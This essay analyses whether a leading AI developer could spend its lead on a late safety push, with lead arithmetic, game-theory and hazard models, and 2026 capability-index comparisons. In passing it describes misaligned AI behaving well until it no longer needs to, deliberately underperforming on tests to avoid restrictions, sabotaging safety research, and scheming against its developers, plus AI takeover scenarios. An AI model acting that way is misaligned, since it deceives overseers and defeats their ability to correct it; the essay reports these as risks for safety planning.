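# Can a Leading AI Developer Slow Down Late for Safety? Market Structure, Leads and Race Models

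## What a late safety push is and what it depends on

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think that AI able to outperform human experts in every field could escape its developers' control. They work on alignment, which means giving a system the goals its developers intend, and on control, which means preventing harm from a system that nobody can fully trust. Both kinds of work take time, and a less careful rival may overtake a developer that stops to check its work.

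One proposal is for the leading AI developer to make a late safety push, which means slowing or stopping capability work when it is close to the most dangerous systems and putting the time and resources into safety instead. The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given time, and any developer behind it is a follower. The lead is the time a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. A late safety push lets followers catch up, which people in the field call spending, or burning, the lead.

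A late safety push differs from an early pause in its timing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was the strongest public model at the time, and later models have far surpassed it, so this would have been an early pause. In a late push, the leader runs at full speed until the dangerous systems are near. It waits mainly because safety researchers can then study those systems and use them to help with the research.

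Delaying a product release does not necessarily slow capability work. A company can withhold a finished model from customers while using it internally, including to build the next one. It can also slow its training runs while continuing to sell its existing models, which matters if it needs the revenue.

A late push is also temporary, since the leader means to resume, unlike an indefinite halt such as Plan S ("Shut it all down") in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the scenario's authors sympathise with a halt but expect it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, points in *Introducing Plan A* to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

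### Where the idea comes from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His answer depended on how long the transition to superintelligence takes and how far apart the competing projects are. If the transition takes days and the next project is months behind, the first one finishes alone, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom also argued that a project afraid of being overtaken has a reason to invest less in safety. A long lead therefore gives its holder room to be careful, and possibly a great deal of power. Whether any single actor can get that far ahead remains unsettled.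 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, passes on a list of open strategic questions that includes this one and whether humans can cooperate to restrain AI development at all.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines a leading AI company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within a year. It also has more than six months, but less than two years, before there is much chance that anyone else deploys such a system. Karnofsky describes Magma as choosing between action risk, which is that it may build something that takes control away from humans, and inaction risk, which is that somebody less careful may build the same thing if Magma holds back. Magma's position is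 easier than a real developer's in one respect, because it already knows roughly how close it is and how long it has, and a real developer would have to find out both.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Joshua Clymer took the perspective of the same imaginary company, Magma, and was more explicit about timing. His rule of thumb was that Magma should scale up aggressively until its AI systems meaningfully accelerate its own software research. Until then, most of its safety effort should go into preparation.

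Later in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities into five levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He chose political will because it largely determines how much time anyone gets.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Time for safety | What happens with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Large safety investment and a slow, controlled takeoff |
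| B | The US government secures a lead for safety | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Misalignment work, then a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little backing | Almost none | Risk reduction on limited computing power |
| E | Next to nobody | None | Attempts to build political will |

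"Handoff" here means leaving further safety research to AI systems that seem trustworthy enough to do it. Plan C is the purest case of a late safety push, in which one company acts alone and has months to devote to it. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are his own judgements and are not based on experiments. He concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leadership of AI companies unusually important.

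Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. It uses the same letters for its plans, with slightly different definitions, and calls Plan C "Burn the Lead". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces estimates by Greenblatt's co-author Eli Lifland, who gives Plan C a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, against 25% for Plan D, a race at close to full speed. His median estimate of the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of a takeover is about 1.1 years under Plan C and about 1 year under Plan D, a difference of roughly five weeks. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the 15-point difference must come from how the company uses its people and computers, and little from the extra time. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. *AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan".

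### The arithmetic of a lead

How much time does a lead buy? Measure capability in months of progress at normal speed. The leader starts L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of normal speed, while the followers carry on as before. Each month the gap shrinks by 1 − s, so the followers draw level after L/(1 − s) months. Had the leader kept going at full speed, it would have reached that same level L months sooner, because it started L months ahead. The delay it gains is therefore L, whatever s is. For a lead of four months:

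| Leader's speed (s) | Followers draw level after | Leader at full speed would have reached that level after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 4 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 40 months | 36 months | 4 months |

The same holds for safety effort, if speed is proportional to the staff and computing power used for capability work. A leader that moves a share 1 − s of its resources to safety for L/(1 − s) months puts the equivalent of L months of the whole company's work into safety. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but puts less into safety each month, so the total is the same.

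The choice of s still matters because it determines where the extra time falls. A full stop puts all four extra months at one level of capability. Half speed spreads them over the next four months' worth of progress, so researchers can examine a series of stronger systems but have less extra time with each. Suppose the dangerous systems are six months of normal progress away and the lead is four months. A follower would reach them in ten months, so the leader can also take up to ten, at an average of 0.6 times normal speed. If the leader wants to arrive a month before the follower, it can gain at most three extra months.

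All of this assumes that followers keep their pace, which they may not. If they speed up by a quarter once the leader slows to half speed, they draw level after five and a third months instead of eight, and the leader gains only two and two thirds months. With a full stop it would have gained 3.2 months, so the gain now depends on how much the leader slows down. The assumption can also understate the leader's gain, since followers who learn mainly by copying the leader will slow down when there is less to copy.

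The calculation also assumes that the leader's model and methods don't reach rivals. A rival that steals the trained model can eliminate much of the lead at once, and a leader that publishes its methods shortens the lead more gradually. Security is therefore part of a late push, because losing the lead also removes the time available for safety work.

### Comparing the lead with the safety tax

Whether L is enough depends on the safety tax, which is the extra time or money a safe system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, AI Futures Project executive director Daniel Kokotajlo compares this tax to the price of seat belts and airbags, which a car maker has to pay to build a safe car. He adds that a tax in money or computing power easily becomes a tax in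 time, because a training run that shares its computers takes longer.

Part of the tax may be a one-time delay, such as three months spent redesigning a training process. A developer with a four-month lead could take those three months and stay ahead, but if the work took six months, its followers would catch up with two months of work still to do. Another part may be ongoing. If safe methods permanently slow progress by a tenth, the bottom row of the table applies and a four-month lead lasts 40 months. Such a tax would add little more than a month to a takeoff that would otherwise take a year.

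Nobody knows how large the tax will be, and much of the disagreement over Plan C is about its size. Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, mainly because some failures can stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong goals might recognise its situation and behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test, fix and test again. He also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and to start some training runs over, which would add to the delay. If he is right, Greenblatt's two to nine months would be too short even if the company used them all well.

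It is an expert's judgement, though, of the time needed to solve the problem. A leader that cannot finish may still lower the risk, for example by catching a dangerous system that it would otherwise have deployed. A short lead is worth something if safety improves gradually with effort, but very little if a system is about as dangerous with half the work done as with none.

### Racing and pacing as a game

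The arithmetic shows how much time a leader could take, but not whether it would want to take it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a simple place to start. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (limiting capability to what safety work can support). In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

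| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Both pacing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by racing instead.

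The conclusion depends on the payoff of 4, which represents a developer that would rather win an unsafe race than share a safe one. If each developer instead takes seriously the chance of destroying itself along with everyone else, that payoff might be 2. Against a rival that paces, pacing then yields 3 and racing yields 2, so mutual pacing is also an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains one because a developer that paces alone still gets 0. Each developer would therefore be willing to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

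In both versions, the developers start level and each chooses once, at the same time. In a late safety push, the leader starts ahead and can change its mind when it sees a follower closing in. While the lead lasts, pacing reduces the leader's margin but leaves it in first place. The hope behind Plan C is that a company in something like a prisoner's dilemma can act for a few months as if it were not in one.

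### Four premises

That hope needs four things to be true, and a late safety push can fail on any one of them.

- Late time is valuable. Safety work done close to the most dangerous systems has to reduce risk by enough to justify the ground the leader gives up, and by more than the same months would have done earlier.
- A sufficient lead exists, and the leader knows it. The lead that counts is the one over the nearest developer that would not slow down too. A company that sees only its rivals' released models can misjudge it badly.
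- The leader gains by spending it. The people who decide must prefer a safer system and a thinner margin to the revenue and influence that come with staying far ahead, and their investors must let them act on that preference.
- The leader's restraint lowers the total risk. If followers carry on at full speed and one of them builds the dangerous system carelessly, the leader has made its own system safer without making the world much safer. This is Magma's inaction risk, and it grows as the lead runs out.

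## Why a developer might save its lead for the end

A developer with a four-month lead could slow down right away, but the case for waiting rests on four claims: safety research goes faster when researchers can study the systems that matter and use them to help, most of the danger lies near the end, people are more willing to make sacrifices for safety when they can see the danger, and a company can use a lead only once. A company that accepts all four can still do plenty of safety research early, because the claims are about when it should give up capability progress for that research.

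### What researchers gain by waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) divides AI development into two phases. In the first, artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI with the full range of human abilities) does not exist yet, so safety researchers work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In the second, AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers can then study the real system, change it and use it to work on its own safety problems. Bostrom calls the resulting progress a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for weeks to months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and very little progress after that.

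If he is right, a month just after the system exists is worth much more than a month before it. Bostrom also finds a pause in which the leader uses up its own lead relatively attractive compared with other pauses. It needs no regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that there is little room for such a pause at present, because it is unclear who is ahead and any lead amounts to a few months.

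The rough-draft alignment roadmap for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turns the idea into a schedule for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company prepares until AI triples the productivity of its research staff. It then uses AI heavily for safety work while it keeps scaling up. It pauses when the AI is just capable enough to take over the work, including building its successors, and tries to make the AI trustworthy before handing over. The pause uses most of the lead, but the company keeps some in reserve so that the AI systems that take over the work also have time to be careful.

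The main reason to pause at that point and no sooner is that AI can by then speed up safety research more. One estimate in the roadmap assumes that when AI speeds up capability research by a factor x, it speeds up safety research by x to the power 0.6. Safety research would then go about 1.9 times as fast as before when x is 3, and about 5 times as fast when x is 15. It gets faster but falls further behind capability research for as long as both continue. If a company pauses capability research when x is 15, its safety research can continue at about 5 times its original speed.

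The need for human checking may limit how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose a fifth of the research is checking that only humans can do. Making everything else five times as fast would then make the whole only 2.8 times as fast, and no AI could make it more than five times as fast. Much safety research is conceptual and hard to check, and current AI systems are good at producing plausible but wrong arguments. A system with the wrong goals could also sabotage the work. This limit is one reason for the roadmap's recommendation not to go beyond the stopping point, because with smarter AI the company would have to hold the research back until people understood it.

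### Recognising the moment

The second claim is that the danger comes mainly at the end. A developer has little reason to give up any of its lead while its systems are too weak to take over or to help much with safety research. But systems just short of the stopping point are no longer that weak, and the roadmap's plan accepts a substantial risk of takeover before that point in exchange for more time after it.

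It also says the company should make an exception and slow earlier if its control methods will fail before the stopping point, if its lead is large enough to cover both pauses, or if its security is poor and its rivals advance mostly by stealing its work. In that last case, slowing early loses the company almost none of its lead, because its rivals slow down too.

All of this assumes that the company can tell when it has reached the stopping point. That point depends on what an AI could do after further work, which nobody can determine from a test score, and an AI that wants to avoid restrictions might deliberately underperform. The roadmap predicts that real companies will miss the stopping point by scaling past the relevant thresholds too quickly, and that AI systems will end up in charge because humans have become too slow to follow events.

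A company could set a tripwire, meaning a measurement agreed in advance that starts the slowdown. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post of June 2026, briefly considers such triggers. How much a tripwire helps depends on the test behind it. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Repeated tests quickly expose a very dangerous system, but they do not reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom finds that a developer does better by responding to test results than by fixing the length of its pause beforehand, provided that the people in charge base their decisions on the results.

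### Willingness to pay, and pressure to go on

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks that political will could change dramatically as evidence of danger accumulates and AI affects more people's lives. That supports a late push for a slowdown. Bostrom also warns against pausing too early, because if nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. Clear evidence of danger might even persuade the nearest follower to stop as well, which would lengthen the leader's pause.

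The systems that frighten people are also the most valuable ones yet. Customers want them, investors have paid for them, and the company's own researchers can see how much faster the next model would come. The roadmap assumes a leadership willing to slow down for several months, but even these leaders lean towards going ahead. It also describes as very plausible that a government would remain unconvinced after a company had caught its AI scheming, that is, working covertly against its developers. The evidence of danger and the temptation to continue grow together, and a late push for safety works only if the evidence outweighs the temptation.

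A developer with a four-month lead that uses three months of it to slow down this year has one month left for the end, unless it pulls ahead again. But a saved lead can be lost to theft or a rival's discovery, and it has no value if the company is never willing to use it. I put more weight on this last risk than advocates of late timing usually do, because a company that has never slowed down has given nobody a reason to believe that it will.

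Some problems would take longer to solve than any lead could last. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2040* scenario, as wanting the transition to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. He and his colleagues are worried about job losses, concentrated power and governments having too little time to make policy, as well as loss of control. Legislatures and labour markets will not adjust in the two to nine months that Greenblatt allows for Plan C. A late push on safety could give a company time to repair its own system, but the rest of society would need to have started adjusting much earlier.

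### State hazard and step hazard

Waiting can itself be dangerous, because someone may steal or misuse the system a developer already has, or the system may escape. State hazard is this danger per unit of time at a given level of capability. Step hazard is the one-off danger of moving to a stronger system. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk". A pause prolongs exposure to state hazard in the hope of reducing step hazard.

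Some invented numbers show when the exchange is a good one. A company has a system with a state hazard of 1% a month. If it moved to the next system today, the chance of catastrophe would be 20%. Each month of safety work removes a fixed fraction k of whatever step hazard remains. The total risk of pausing for t months and then taking the step is

1 − 0.99^t × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − k)^t).

| Length of pause | Total risk if k is 15% a month | Total risk if k is 3% a month |
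|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 months | 14.9% | 20.7% |
| 8 months | 12.8% | 22.2% |
| 12 months | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| 24 months | 21.8% | 29.0% |

With fast learning, the best pause lasts eight months. After that, the remaining step hazard is so small that another month of work removes less risk than another month of exposure adds, and by two years the company would have done better not to pause. With slow learning, where k is below about 4%, every month of the pause, including the first, adds more risk than it removes.

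The same formula can compare an early pause with a late one. Suppose the company can pause for four months. Early on, its system is weak, so the state hazard is only 0.1% a month, but researchers learn slowly and k is 3%. Pausing then brings the total risk to 18.0%. Pausing late, with a state hazard of 1% a month and a k of 15%, brings it to 14.0%. But if k is only 6% in the late pause, the total is 18.9% and the company should have paused early. A late pause is safer than an early one only if the faster learning outweighs the extra danger of having a more capable system during the pause.

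### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's own model has the same structure, with ordinary death as the danger of waiting. He considers only people alive now, and asks when a launch of superintelligence would give them the longest expected lives. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch at a continuous yearly rate r. Expected life is longest if the launch comes when that risk has fallen to

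p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, for an average of 40 more years of life, and m₁ at 1/1,400, on the assumption that superintelligence would bring everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. For an initial risk of 50%, his formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (launch at once) | None |
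| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because quick progress soon completes the work and very slow progress leaves little to wait for. Once Bostrom adds the safety windfall, a preference for earlier benefits and some aversion to risk, the best pause after AGI exists is often months or a few years. He sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in many of his scenarios it is also best to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default.

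The first half of that advice, to hurry, has drawn the most anger. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom is weighing. A company can follow the second half, to pause at the end, without having hurried beforehand.

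Leaving out future generations matters more, and Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission when the whole human future is at risk. He puts the yearly chance of death for an average person at 0.75% and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs background dangers against the risk of launching. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

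The disagreement over future generations matters little for a late pause by one company. If the risk starts high and safety work is making real progress, both Bostrom and Carlsmith would want more time than a four-month lead provides. Deaths from old age over four months would hardly change the decision. A rise in the state hazard could change it, for example because capable AI makes biological weapons easier to produce. Bostrom sees this as a reason to keep the late pause short, while Carlsmith sees it as a reason to pause earlier.

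### Overhang

Chip factories keep running while a developer pauses, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. When the pause ends, the developer can use the additional chips and better methods all at once. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and the objection to pausing is that it makes later progress faster and more dangerous than steady progress would have been. Bostrom adds that the world would have missed the chance to get used to the systems in between.

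The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the available computing power also doubles every year, a developer could train with about 1.8 times its initial effective computing power after four months, and about 1,000 times after four years. Overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a long halt than to a late push. The four-year figure may also be too high, since Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers less computing power for experiments.

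Under the plan for a long slowdown that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, governments would destroy the computing power built since their deal if the deal broke down. A single company is unlikely to destroy its own chips while its rivals keep theirs. It can use them for safety work during the pause and then increase the size of its training runs in small steps, testing each new system before it builds the next. But if the company has spent its whole lead, a follower will have caught up by then, and each small step will put the company further behind. The part of the lead that the roadmap holds in reserve would therefore also have to cover the time these steps take.

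## How far ahead the leading developer is

A developer can be ahead in released models, internal models, computing power or revenue. Released models are the easiest to compare because anyone can test them. Internal models, which a developer uses but has not released, matter most for a late slowdown because they are the ones it would slow work on. Computing power limits how large a model a developer can train and how many copies it can run at once. Revenue pays for some of that computing power and makes investors more willing to fund the rest.

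In 2026 different companies led in different respects. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter essay from the second quarter, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, but its models could not keep pace with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built two huge data centres and was renting one to Anthropic because it could not use it. An investor's analysis from July, *The Warring States Period*, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX was also renting chips to Alphabet, Google's parent company, for $920 million a month. OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of everyone else in revenue, and Anthropic's was running at an estimated $60 billion a year or more.

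The company with the most chips may have weaker models than a company that rents its chips. Nobody can convert chips or revenue directly into months of lead, so published estimates mostly compare released models.

### First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

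GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has held it for 100 days. Epoch counts 17 more leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times". But the leading developer often stayed the same because one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5 Pro took over from GPT-5.

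A recount by company, using Epoch's data from September 2026, gives nine changes of leader up to June 2026. OpenAI then regained first place with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic took it back with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, bringing the total to eleven.

| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
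| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | – |

OpenAI was in first place for 81% of the time from the release of GPT-4 to 9 November 2026, and for 75% of the time after GPT-4 lost the top spot. Excluding GPT-4's long run, companies that took first place kept it for a median of 78 days.

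The count of lead changes is sensitive to small differences in score. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In its July data, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.29 points, so the June change of company did not appear. By September, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.77 points. Globaia, a website that also uses Epoch's data, counts twelve changes between companies, while the table above has eleven.

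The number of days a company stays in first place is also different from the lead it could use up by slowing down. OpenAI stayed first for 180 days from December 2025 by releasing four record models in a row, but a rival might have been close behind each of them. A better measure is the time from a record model's release until another company released one at least as good. For the 17 record models after GPT-4 in Epoch's September data, the median is 86 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the shortest lead, at 16 days, and OpenAI's o3 had the longest, at 216 days.

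Even o3's seven-month lead depends on a difference of 0.15 points. o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025, and 84 days later xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.91. If Grok 4 counts as having caught up, the lead falls to less than three months.

### Turning points into months

Epoch finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found a rise of 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At either of the recent rates, one point equals about 25 days of progress.

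In September, Lee of Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.1, a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch also published scores of 167 and 165 for them that month, also two points apart. A two-point gain takes 1.7 months at 14 points a year and 1.6 months at 15, so OpenAI's lead was under two months.

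The newest scores give a longer lead, this time to Anthropic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and 169 for Astra. The five-point gap corresponds to 4.0 to 4.3 months of progress at the usual pace.

But that pace may be out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If OpenAI has sped up by as much, five points amount to only about two months. Fable 5.2's score fits a faster pace, since Epoch's September trend would have put the top score in early November at about 168, with 174 at the very edge of its 90% range. Bogaart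 and colleagues point out that this is just one model.

The scores are uncertain. In the September data, Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of more than five months of progress at 14 points a year, and GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is almost the same. The order of the two models may be more certain than this overlap suggests, because both are scored on many of the same tests, and an error that raises both scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. In the autumn Epoch adopted a statistical method that can directly estimate how likely one model is to be better than another (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

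With this method, Epoch is 99% confident that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only 72% confident that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in late September. That leaves roughly a one in four chance that OpenAI lost first place within three weeks of taking it, even though its model still held the record.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics, with a record 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Software engineering is probably the better guide for a company that wants to know how soon a rival could automate AI research. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents. Yet OpenAI ranked first on the ECI for much of that time.

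The leader also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Just before Fable 5.2's release, Google was ahead of Anthropic on this respected index while OpenAI held the record on another.

### The developers behind the front two

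A leader has to consider every developer that might continue at full speed, and some are much closer behind than others. The table lists the highest-scoring model from each of eight developers in Epoch's September data, which include releases up to mid-August. It converts each model's gap to the leader into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
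| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

If Anthropic had slowed down alone in August, OpenAI could have caught up within about three weeks. If OpenAI had slowed down as well, the two would have had a lead of more than four months over every other developer.

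Developers further back can also change position quickly. In May, Second Thoughts expected Google and the other competitors to find it very hard to catch up, and in August Google was still more than four months behind. By early November, Google had a model that led the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 displaced it.

Some of the followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot take back once others have copies. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the top score rises in jumps. A new record model immediately widens the gap in points, but not the gap in months, which is measured from when the leaders reached the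 follower's current score. Conversions from points to months, including those in the table above, can therefore be wrong by a few months.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Bogaart and colleagues report that a model that far behind, the open-weight GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch's offline tests, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It did so by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. It failed to do the same with Chrome.

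Chinese developers make several of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 they have trailed American developers by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Newer data suggest a lag near the low end of that range. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, but lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. It was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind OpenAI.

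Second Thoughts estimates that the real gap is larger, at about eight months, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. The essay also argues that Chinese developers rely on American models to generate training data and to learn which approaches work, so their progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. China also has far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China.

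### What companies keep inside

All of these figures depend on when companies release their models, and a company may use a model for months before it does. Measure how far each company's best internal model is ahead of its best released one, in months of progress. The lead that matters for a late push is then

lead in internal models = lead in released models + leader's internal margin − follower's internal margin.

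The leader can measure the first two terms on the right, though the first only roughly, but it has to guess the third. Suppose that in September OpenAI had an internal model one month ahead of Astra, while Anthropic had one three months ahead of Fable 5.1. OpenAI led by 1.7 months in released models, but it would then have been 0.3 months behind in internal models, with no direct way to find out.

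Margins of that size are realistic. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs. According to Second Thoughts, the only other people who could use it were Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, around two months after the announcement. OpenAI ranked first on the ECI throughout that period, and Epoch's July data list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score.

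In the autumn, too, a rival that judged Anthropic by its released model would have underestimated it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, this model is a variant of Model 3 in METR's report, while METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic is for a newer internal system, Model 4. Anthropic therefore already had a successor in use when it set its record in November, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

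Anthropic may have had a better model in internal use while OpenAI led in released models. If Anthropic's staff used Fable 5.2 for two months before its release, roughly the time between the Mythos announcement and the release of Fable 5, they had it by about 10 September, a week after Astra took first place. The two-month figure is a guess, and OpenAI may also have had a better unreleased model.

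A company may also release a model to only some customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox. Competitors may hear about results like these without being able to test the model.

### Can a leader know that it leads?

A leader can look for indirect evidence of its rivals' progress. A rival's purchases of computing power limit what it can train, and employees hired from a rival may know roughly how far it had got. Internal models can also have visible effects. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. A competitor could have inferred from this that some company had a model that was good at finding vulnerabilities, but not how good that model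 was at AI research.

Guesses about unreleased models are often wrong. In the spring, Second Thoughts reported speculation that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-5.5 and could quickly follow it with a GPT-5.6 that might take the lead. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and scored below Fable 5 on the ECI.

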